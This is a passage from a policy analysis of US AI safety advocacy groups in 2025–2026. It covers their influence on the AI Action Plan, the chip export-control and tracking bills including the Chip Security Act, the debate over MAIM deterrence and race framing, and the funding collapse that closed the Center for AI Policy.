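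| ARI | Weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts | Not in the 2024 letters | New |
| CAIP | Mandatory national security audits | Federal permits for the most capable systems, 2024 | Narrowed |
| CAIP | None | Government power to stop unsafe projects | Dropped |

IAPS kept most of its position on chips. It proposed location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. IAPS told the administration that the checks would help trade as well as enforcement, because companies could sell to riskier regions such as the Middle East with less fear that the chips would end up in China.

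IAPS asked for less on outside testing in 2025 than it had before. Its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, written under the Biden order, had argued that independent evaluators need sufficient access, expertise and resources. In 2025, IAPS asked for guidance that would help companies welcome such testing and protect good-faith researchers from legal liability. Neither request would have required companies to give evaluators access, but the earlier one set a standard for what good access meant.

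The proposed Center of Excellence was the boldest relabeling. It would sit in NIST, advance the science of evaluation, test models with their developers, write standards and work with other countries' AI institutes. IAPS wrote that the government could create it by "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" AISI, so long as these functions had a "center of gravity" somewhere. Officials were deciding AISI's future that month, and the proposal gave them a way to drop the name and keep the work. IAPS, a leading safety think tank, also showed them that it would not fight to keep the institution as it was.

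Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), by contrast, kept the name "AI Safety Institute" (AISI) and included the institute in six recommendations, on subjects ranging from biosecurity to scams against the elderly. But it did not repeat its request, made five months earlier, that Congress establish AISI in law. ARI wrote that it had concentrated on steps the executive branch could begin in 2025, which partly explains the omission. However, it also urged the administration in the same comment to back two other bills in Congress, on remote access to chips and on deepfakes, so it could also have supported AISI's bill there. ARI made the request again in 2026.

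CAIP retreated furthest in substance. In April 2024 it had published a model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most capable AI systems. That agency could have refused a permit, whereas the auditors in CAIP's March summary would report their findings and leave it to the security agencies to act. This change counts as dilution under the definition this account uses. But CAIP had started to compromise before Trump took office, when it endorsed the House bill for a voluntary testing center. And compulsory outside audits would still have gone beyond the Biden order, under which companies reported the results of their own tests.

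### A rights group's answer

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) also tailored its comment to the administration. CDT (2025) based its argument on two executive orders and a budget office memorandum from Trump's first term, which had told agencies to protect privacy and civil rights when they used AI. It presented its requests as a continuation of the president's own policy. It also invoked the AI race between countries, warning that if Washington restricted open models, whose weights anyone can download, models from authoritarian countries would replace them around the world.

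CDT differed in asking that NIST's standards cover discrimination, privacy harms and systems that do not work, as well as chemical and biological weapons. It wanted federal agencies to test for bias, notify people affected by high-risk systems and let them appeal. It expressed "deep alarm" at reports that Elon Musk's DOGE office was using AI to decide on layoffs and spending cuts. The closest ARI came was asking agencies planning layoffs to try to keep their AI experts.

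CDT could criticize the new administration more easily because the administration had already publicly rejected its concerns, while the safety groups still hoped to get something from it. CDT and the safety groups agreed on NIST, and CDT cited ARI's 2024 coalition letter to defend the agency's expertise. They disagreed more about open models. CDT found that the evidence did not justify restrictions, while MIRI asked the government to limit the spread of dangerous AI.

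### What the other comments contained

The government received 10,068 comments that answered its question, and two teams used language models to sort them. The Institute for Progress' *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313, or about 93 percent, came from individuals. Most of these were very short and hostile to AI, and around 95 percent concerned copyright, often its effects on artists. The think tank set the individuals' comments aside and had an AI system extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organizations. It then sorted them into 20 topics, allowing more than one topic for each recommendation.

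Infrastructure drew 1,129 recommendations, security 721, evidence about AI risks 605 and export controls 194. Think tanks leaned toward security and export controls, as IAPS did, while the frontier developers as a group tended not to discuss evidence about risks. Of the recommendations that named a responsible agency, about 8 percent named NIST or AISI. The Institute for Progress also found a group of requests for a well-funded "AI Security Institute", so the safety groups were not the only ones using the word "security".

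*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), the Harvard study whose headline percentages on civil society and Big Tech came up in the debate over CAISI, used a different method. The researchers read 45 responses by hand, including CAIP's. For the full set, they first compared the language models GPT-4 Turbo, from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, from Google. The models' classifications matched almost perfectly for the type of institution behind each comment, but only about 85 percent of the time for the commenters' "worldviews". The researchers chose Gemini because it was cheaper, discarded 485 comments as vague or unserious, and used the model to assign up to two of six worldviews to each of the remaining 9,583.

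The study's "civil society" group holds 9,318 comments and includes individuals. Its 94 percent figure for civil society therefore describes thousands of private citizens, most of them angry about copyright, far more than it describes advocacy organizations.

The model's instructions also affect how it would classify a safety group. "Safety Advocate" was one of the six labels, for people who put long-term and catastrophic risks first. But the researchers told the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition, and they listed "adversary", "emerging threats" and "export controls" among the phrases that indicate that label. IAPS's executive summary fits that description from its opening lines. A classifier built this way can detect a change in a group's wording but not whether its demands have changed. Carvão and colleagues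 also concluded from their close reading that civil society rejects national security as the main frame for AI policy, which was true of the rights groups they quoted but not of IAPS or the CAIS Action Fund.

### The plan of July 2025

The White House published the plan on July 23. Its signatories called it a "roadmap to victory" in the AI race, but it was more favorable to the safety groups than that phrase suggests. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability research (the study of how models work inside), model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

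The plan included measures similar to several of the March requests. The White House told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, much as IAPS and ARI had wanted. It also told agencies to explore location verification for advanced chips, which IAPS had asked the government to study. Laboratories with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, a requirement similar to ARI's third recommendation. CAIP had wanted faster research into explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, and the plan included a research program on interpretability and control.

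The plan did not adopt the requests that would have bound American developers, and it required neither audits nor reports of training runs. It did use federal contracts to influence developers, as ARI had suggested, but the condition was that language models be free of "ideological bias" and was unrelated to weapons. ARI had asked the administration to keep and strengthen the Biden-era framework for chip exports, and IAPS had asked for a revised version, but Trump rescinded the framework before the plan appeared. In comments published by the defense think tank CNAS (2025), Janet Egan saw that decision as an early sign of a turn from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it. MIRI wanted coordination with China, but the plan treated Chinese influence in international bodies as something to counter.

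The groups that had asked for the least had the most to welcome in the plan. IAPS published its staff's reactions under the heading "A Very Promising Start" and praised proposals for dealing with "critical AGI risks", meaning risks from AI with broadly human-level abilities. This was more direct than anything in its March summary. IAPS's official statement, *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, credited the administration with "essential steps" on security but said that success would depend on careful implementation. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) listed federal evaluations first and welcomed the recognition that powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", but also cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. By then, CAIP had laid off most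 of its staff.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that the plan "reflects and incorporates many of the policy recommendations" in the public comments. That is probably right, but the comments contained thousands of recommendations, so almost any plan would have matched many of them.

The safety groups' most successful request, for government testing of AI models, was also one of the most common. Carvão and colleagues report that Anthropic asked the government to preserve AISI and to develop national security evaluations with companies. The Institute for Progress (2025), which works on innovation policy in general, also asked for such evaluations, and Microsoft wanted proper resources for NIST. If any of these requests influenced officials, the influence may have come from the larger companies rather than from IAPS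 or ARI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also assigned testing to CAISI seven weeks before the plan came out, so on this point the plan largely confirmed an earlier decision.

The administration may also have influenced the groups. They had read Trump's order before they wrote their comments, and they picked requests that would fit it. A group that asks mainly for what officials already want will see many of its requests granted, even if its comment has no effect.

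Adoption of a request that only one group made would be better evidence of influence, but these requests had little success. IAPS proposed a council called REACT that could quickly assemble experts when a new AI threat appeared, and wanted the government to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector. The plan includes neither proposal. It also omits the audits CAIP requested and the weapons safeguards ARI wanted for contractors.

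Location checks are the recommendation most likely to have influenced the plan, because the idea is specific and IAPS had published on it more than a year before the plan came out. But the effect of the March comment is hard to isolate. The CAIS Action Fund wanted the checks to be mandatory, and the Institute for Progress found that location features for chips were a recurring theme in the export control recommendations. IAPS's footnotes cite *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024. If the think tanks did put location checks on the government's agenda, they may well have done it through those earlier papers and the briefings around them, before the White House asked for comments.

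## Chip export controls and the argument over China

IAPS, ARI, CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund all wanted tighter limits on the AI chips that reach China, as did many members of Congress who had little interest in AI safety. These allies could deliver votes that the safety groups couldn't, but working with them also encouraged the groups to describe AI as a race against China. Others in the field consider that description dangerous in itself.

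### How the controls work

The Commerce Department controls chip exports through licenses. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds, or the most advanced machines for making such chips. Commerce can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or move the thresholds. It can also blacklist a foreign company, so that suppliers need a license to sell to it.

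Chips suit export controls because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, Nvidia designs most of the ones in use, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of Nvidia's. Chips are also much harder to copy than a model's weights, which anyone with access can duplicate in minutes.

China hawks support the controls because a country with fewer chips trains weaker models and runs fewer copies of them, so the United States keeps its lead. Safety groups often use this argument too, but many also support the controls because chips can be counted. A government that knows where the large clusters are also knows who could train a dangerous model. It can then set rules for those owners, or check whether another country is keeping an agreement. Biden's order applied the same logic at home by requiring companies to report their largest computing clusters.

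Protecting the US lead and tracking China's chips can conflict as aims. A ban on sales protects the lead, but it also pushes China to make its own chips, which Washington can't track. Selling China chips with trackers in them would reduce that pressure and let Washington track the chips, but it would shrink the lead. The conflict mattered little in 2025, because the administration was loosening the controls and supporters of both aims opposed that.

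### The H20 and the H200

The safety groups had reason for some optimism at first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom several of them had endorsed, supported export controls, which his department enforces.

The first dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay under the thresholds. It was slow at raw calculation but had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the administration required a license for it, which stopped sales. The administration then rescinded the Biden-era export framework that ARI wanted to keep. In July it reversed its decision on the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

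These decisions went against both reasons for the controls. A fee doesn't slow down a Chinese laboratory or reveal where the chips went. Supporters of the sales argued that China would otherwise build its own industry and compete with Nvidia worldwide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still held a version of this view a year later, when he told senators that the nation is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

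Congress had tried to intervene in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the act from that year's defense bill. Sen. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the act, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

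### The bills of 2026

Supporters of controls then proposed more bills. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described four of them. Faisal gave the terms negotiators had reached on three of them by early December. "Blackwell" is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

| Bill | What it would do | Which aim it serves | Status on December 4, 2026 |
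|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restrict remote access | US lead | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips shipped abroad | Countable chips | Cleared for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, with 150 days to align their rules | US lead | Cleared for the defense bill |
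| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad | Both | Separate, though the AI Overwatch Act covers some of the same ground |

The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to the safety groups' own work. Its draft text would accept inspections, company statements or "ping" signals from the chip (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Pings are the kind of location check that IAPS had been promoting since 2024. A company's statement is much weaker evidence because a smuggler can lie, so the bill's value for counting chips depends on which of these methods Commerce requires.

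In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its actions support his account. By December it had built tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, and Faisal reports that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it.

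ARI was the most visible safety group in this debate and favored all three bills now headed for inclusion in the defense bill. In 2024 it had campaigned for AISI with the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia. The council opposed the bills, arguing that they could hurt American competitiveness.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the three bills in the first half of 2026, and in July senators moved to add them to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credited Banks with getting his bill included. ARI's spokesman Chris MacKenzie said in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) that "the hurdle these bills need to clear is getting the White House onboard," the same obstacle that had defeated the GAIN AI Act.

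### The smuggling testimony

When MacKenzie said this on November 9, a scandal had already made it harder for the White House to side with Nvidia. Jensen Huang had confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US authorities suspect her of spying for China and suspect Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

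Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him before the end of the month. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" for limiting exports. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a chip loophole. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

Huang and Nvidia had long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's most advanced chips into China. But on December 3, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and in June 2025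 Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

In his written statement, Huang said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". If both are true, they make a good case for the Chip Security Act, because the largest seller is admitting that it can't tell where its products end up. Huang did not say how many chips had reached China, so his testimony doesn't show how much the smuggling helped Chinese developers.

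The committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, backed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final defense bill on December 4, and provisions can still drop out late, as the GAIN AI Act did. Washington was still allowing sales of H200 chips case by case, although Nvidia had stopped making them.

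Lawmakers blamed Lutnick, whom the safety groups had praised on export controls, for the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies. Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. The Banking Committee authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The safety groups deserve some credit for the content of the Chip Security Act, given IAPS's earlier work on location checks. They have a weaker claim to credit for the bills' progress, because Banks and other China hawks already had the measures in the Senate text in July, and the scandal then made the measures politically harder to remove.

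### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, was the most ambitious attempt to combine AI safety with national security. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Chip controls fall under nonproliferation, one of the strategy's three principles. The paper compares AI chips to the uranium in nuclear weapons and calls for governments to track the location of every chip. Another principle, competitiveness, includes making chips in America.

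The deterrence part was new. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state that builds superintelligence before anyone else could dominate every other state.
2. It could also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to fear both its success and its failure.
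3. Those rivals can stop it. They can sabotage the project covertly, attack its data centers with malware or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers or their power supply.
4. Wrecking such a project is much easier than building one, so a state that tries for superintelligence should expect sabotage.
5. Knowing this, each state holds back.

The paper argues that this already describes the position of the great powers. It proposes making their position more stable through clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, data centers built far from cities, and ways for rivals to check on each other.

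Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm, called the paper the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI and said policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

Others in AI safety were less convinced. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, doubted the argument's first step. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, he pointed out that China might steal American models and stay competitive, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to deter an attack even if it fell behind in AI. He also thought the nuclear comparison was misleading, because a country that launches nuclear missiles can be almost certain of retaliation, while a training run has no comparable moment that everyone would recognize as an attack.

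MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, part of an essay series whose authors speak only for themselves, identified what seems to be MAIM's most important assumption, that there is a level of AI progress outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the decisive progress came from better algorithms on ordinary-looking hardware, a rival might not know what to attack, or when. The essay also compared MAIM with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium, whose members should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first, with force to back it up, whereas MAIM starts with threats and relies on fear to produce restraint.

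Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, could also become less stable as defenses improve. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". *Against racing to AGI* still doesn't classify MAIM as a form of racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

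In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, treats the MAIM argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore use force to stop a rival. This framing makes clear that MAIM could fail simply because leaders don't believe superintelligence is close, or don't want to risk a war over it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, objected that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They conceded that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expected norms to develop, as they did with nuclear deterrence. That may happen, but if the deterrent relies on norms that don't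 exist yet, it doesn't "already" describe the world.

### The case against race framing

The CAIS Action Fund promoted this strategy in the language of a race, even though the strategy's central mechanism is meant to stop one. Critics of race framing worry that officials will remember only the race language.

Critics of treating AI as a race with China have three main concerns. A government that thinks second place means ruin will see safety work as delay, and its rival will respond by speeding up too. Companies can use the same fear to fight rules at home. And negotiating with a country is difficult after telling voters for years that it must lose. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, had asked the administration to coordinate with China partly for this reason.

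The December hearing gives some support to the worry about speed. Scott opened it by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his statement, Huang was just as firm that America must win. Yet Scott wanted to keep advanced chips from China, while Huang had spent years arguing for selling to it. Race framing therefore didn't settle the argument over exports, but it did exclude MIRI's position, since neither side of a race can propose to stop.

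People can argue for export controls without the race argument, as Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, showed at the same hearing. She called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and said separately that the Chinese military should not get to use American AI. She supports all three chip bills. Safety groups could have argued the same way, though perhaps not to a Republican White House in 2025.

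The evidence on domestic rules is mixed. The AI Action Plan required no audits of American developers, but Trump had made dominance the goal before the safety groups wrote their comments, so their choice of words can't have caused that. The Chip Security Act would place a binding duty on American companies, which is more than the groups got from the plan, but the duty covers only chips that leave the country. None of the three bills would require anyone to report a computing cluster or test a model in the United States.

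In July 2026, China's embassy told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This is weak evidence that race framing makes agreement with Beijing harder, because Beijing was objecting to the controls and would have done so whatever reasons Congress gave. The Paris summit is a better example, because China signed the joint statement and the United States declined to. The statement was not binding, so the loss was small.

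### Whether a lead buys time

Supporters of the controls reply that a country far ahead has time to be careful. If American developers reach a dangerous level of capability a year before anyone else, they can stop to test and repair their systems without being overtaken, but they can't if their lead is only a few weeks. On this view, safety groups that help preserve the lead are protecting time that could be used for safety work.

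The reply is right about the choice a leader would have, but someone must also decide to use the time. In March 2025, IAPS estimated that China was about six months behind. Over the following months, the US government did not ask any developer to use part of that lead for safety. American companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China does not protect Anthropic from OpenAI. Even a company that wanted to pause would need a rule that covered its American rivals or an agreement with them.

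The reply assumes a policy that nobody has tried, so events up to December 2026 don't refute it. The government sold exceptions to its controls, smugglers got around them, and Chinese developers rented advanced chips in other countries. Strict controls might have produced a longer lead. But the safety groups' allies in Congress wanted that lead in order to win, and few had promised to slow down once they had it.

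## The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted Congress to pass a law governing how American companies test and release their own models, which the chip bills would not have done. The group stopped work in June 2025 because it ran out of money. CAIP had adjusted its language for the new administration, but it was still asking for binding rules on catastrophic risk when it closed. If donors left because of that demand, other groups had a financial reason to ask for less.

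### The law CAIP wanted

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Licensing powerful models was a respectable idea that year, and OpenAI openly advocated it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CAIP published a model law in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later. CAIP's executive director, Green-Lowe, called the new version "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

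The Center for AI Policy (2025) released this version, the Responsible AI Act, on April 29. It would exempt narrow AI and any developer who spent less than $1 billion on training. Everyone else would need a permit to deploy a model. An independent auditor would first have to confirm that the developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before it issued the permit.

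Green-Lowe argued that auditors needed government backing. Developers invite them voluntarily, often rush them, and usually show them a preview version of the model. If the government could block a release over poor audit results, companies would have to take auditors' objections seriously.

| Other parts of the act | How they would work |
|---|---|
| Data centers and chips | The largest data centers would meet security standards and verify their customers. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. |
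| Liability | Any company or user who helped cause a catastrophe could owe the full damages. Private groups could sue if they had lost at least $1 billion. |
| Emergency powers | The government could intervene if a system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control, and innocent parties would get compensation. |
| Analysis office | Government experts would track AI hardware and software and advise other agencies. |

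The emergency powers in the 2024 version had already drawn criticism. When one critic wrote that they could last six months, Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

CAIP's March submission to the White House left out the power to stop an AI release, but seven weeks later its rewritten proposal for a law again required a permit. CAIP therefore seems more likely to have tailored the March submission to the White House than to have changed its goals. The rewritten proposal gave private auditors more of the work but left the final decision with the government, so it was mostly the same as the 2024 version.

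The Center for AI Policy (CAIP)'s *Model Legislation* described the act as roughly the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". CAIP also offered congressional offices three "bite-sized" policies, on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and safety planning by frontier developers. Offices could use part of the larger bill without naming CAIP.

CAIP asked for mandatory audits rather than a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that staffers responded to the idea of a pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, whereas proposing mandatory audits got him invited back. CAIP, too, adapted its requests to its audience, although it asked for much more than most groups did.

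### What it achieved in Congress

By its own count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years, most of them in the second year. Its eight briefings reached more than 150 staffers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks. Rep. Bill Foster, who later cosponsored the Chip Security Act, spent half an hour at the event.

CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies selling synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe called it "pretty insane" that no other group had endorsed the bill, since terrorists might use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then order it by mail.

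The best evidence of CAIP's influence is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe said such edits might, for example, expand a safety office's powers or protect its officials' financial independence. He did not name the offices because that would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

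A former CAIP research fellow wrote after the closure that the staff didn't really know whether their work had made a difference. This was hard to find out because CAIP expected Congress to act only after years of grassroots organizing or a "warning shot", an AI disaster large enough to change politics but small enough for the government to survive. CAIP wanted to have a bill and good relationships ready for that moment. Even if the strategy was sound, it might have produced little that a donor could see in two years.

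### Why the donors stopped giving

In May 2025 Green-Lowe publicly appealed for money. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten and had $150,000 left, enough to operate until the end of the month. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and CAIP had hired on the assumption that such donations would continue. It reached its full size in January 2025, and then its funding fell by more than half.

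Green-Lowe named eight funders who had turned him down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and MIRI. None gave him specific criticisms. They told him that other groups looked more promising, that third parties had advised against CAIP, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer.

Most public information about the closure comes from people who worked at CAIP. Green-Lowe was trying to save his organization when he wrote his appeal. The former research fellow had little to do with fundraising and was arguing for more spending on advocacy. Funders rarely publish their criticisms of groups they reject, so their side is mostly missing.

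Hiring mistakes are one explanation. The research fellow reported that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements over direction contributed to the departure of two founding members. The fellow at first blamed funders more, but changed position after talking to people who knew the funding world. This part of the account is more credible because it went against the fellow's own argument. Other advocacy groups kept their funding, which also suggests that CAIP had problems of its own.

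Another explanation is that funders held advocacy to an unreasonably high standard. Open Philanthropy's rejection letter, which Green-Lowe later published, is evidence for both explanations. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but cited an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because tax rules and "heightened sensitivities" made money for them scarce. It also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and judged the group's lobbying record too weak.

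Green-Lowe objected that no funder had told him how many meetings or edits to legislation would have been enough. His objection was fair, because the funders' standards were unclear and sometimes conflicted. While Open Philanthropy doubted CAIP's political skill, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, worried that CAIP was becoming too political. The manager told Green-Lowe that CAIP was blurring the distinction between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity, and might give up candor for influence.

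Donors may also have feared political exposure. In a comment under Green-Lowe's appeal, someone who works in government relations suggested that press coverage like Politico's had made federal policy work risky for well-known donors, but didn't know whether this had affected CAIP. "Heightened sensitivities" could refer to the same fear. The timing weakens this explanation, because Politico's article appeared in October 2023 and donors were still generous to CAIP in 2024.

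Another commenter suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had hurt CAIP. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a counterexample because he funded CAIP.

### How much money goes to advocacy

The former research fellow estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, but this figure is very uncertain. The fellow looked through public lists of grants, without doing a full calculation, and got a share below 2 percent. Because many grants are private, the fellow widened the estimate to between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field then offered 2.5 percent as a best guess.

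That share of a guessed total of $800 million a year is $20 million. But the fellow thought the total could be from $400 million to $2 billion, and combining the extremes of both ranges gives $4 million to $300 million. The estimate covers only direct advocacy of the kind a 501(c)(4) does, mainly lobbying. The person who supplied the best guess put the share at 5 to 15 percent on a broader definition.

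In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe (2025) counted people instead of money and estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He left out technical safety research, which would have made the imbalance larger. But many think tank researchers also brief officials, so the two jobs are hard to separate. Both estimates are probably right about the direction of the imbalance, but neither is precise enough to show how much advocacy is missing.

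### Did the change in Washington close CAIP?

Some evidence suggests that the political shift in Washington contributed to CAIP's closure. Its funding collapsed in the months after Trump took office, and at least one funder had lost faith in politics. CAIP was also more exposed to the shift than other groups because the permits it most wanted required a new law from Congress. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), by contrast, could ask an agency for voluntary testing.

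CAIP's troubles began before the 2025 policy shift. The Long-Term Future Fund declined to fund it in March 2024. That spring a co-founder left, partly because political change had proved harder than he expected and he thought superintelligence might arrive before it happened. In its letter, Open Philanthropy blamed CAIP's record and competition from other advocacy groups, and did not mention the new administration.

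Donors also kept funding policy work. In April 2025, Good Ventures, which funds the projects Open Philanthropy recommends, gave IAPS a grant about seven times CAIP's annual budget. IAPS demanded less of policymakers than CAIP did, but it was also a research group inside a charity, so the grant doesn't prove that funders preferred modest demands.

The change in Washington probably made a bill that was already unlikely to pass look like a worse investment. That may have been enough to close CAIP in an already difficult year, but it doesn't explain why Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also a 501(c)(4), survived.

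By comparison, the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, announced that it was moving from policy advocacy to tools for companies that use AI. It made the announcement on February 19, 2025, eight days after Vance's speech in Paris. The tools included software agents to monitor AI risks and programs to verify that AI systems met existing standards. In Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, the institute's founder, Manoj Saxena, attributed the decision to "a clear move away from regulatory oversight".

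The Responsible AI Institute's *From Policy to Practice* (2025) also cites the revocation of Biden's order, but it says the decision followed a six-month review, which must have begun before the 2024 election. As with CAIP, the change in Washington added to something already under way.

The institute could leave advocacy because it could still help its members, including Mastercard, Chevron and KPMG, manage AI risks whatever Congress did. It had also worked more on the responsible use of AI in business than on catastrophic risks. CAIP had no comparable business and depended on donors who wanted a law.

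### Funding and successors after CAIP

CAIP's closure persuaded at least some donors to consider advocacy more seriously. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* credits an essay about the closure with prompting the search for groups to support. The Future of Life Institute, which had not usually funded external 501(c)(4)s, made a grant to Encode in 2025. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP, announced that it would limit its funding of 501(c)(4)s.

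In 2026, *Stop donating to AI safety research* argued that advocacy was still badly underfunded. It counted only three grants for policy work among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025. A commenter named five more, each worth over $1 million. The author replied that these also appeared to have gone to charities rather than 501(c)(4)s.

The post also compares the $310,000 the CAIS Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025 with the more than $100 million spent by the AI industry. This sets one group against an entire industry, but adding a few more safety groups would hardly close the gap.

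Some donors did make large gifts. Anthropic, one of the companies that CAIP's proposed law would have regulated, gave $20 million to start a bipartisan advocacy group. That sum would have funded CAIP for twelve years. The group concentrates on child safety, workers and protections for the public, though it also educates people about AI risk.

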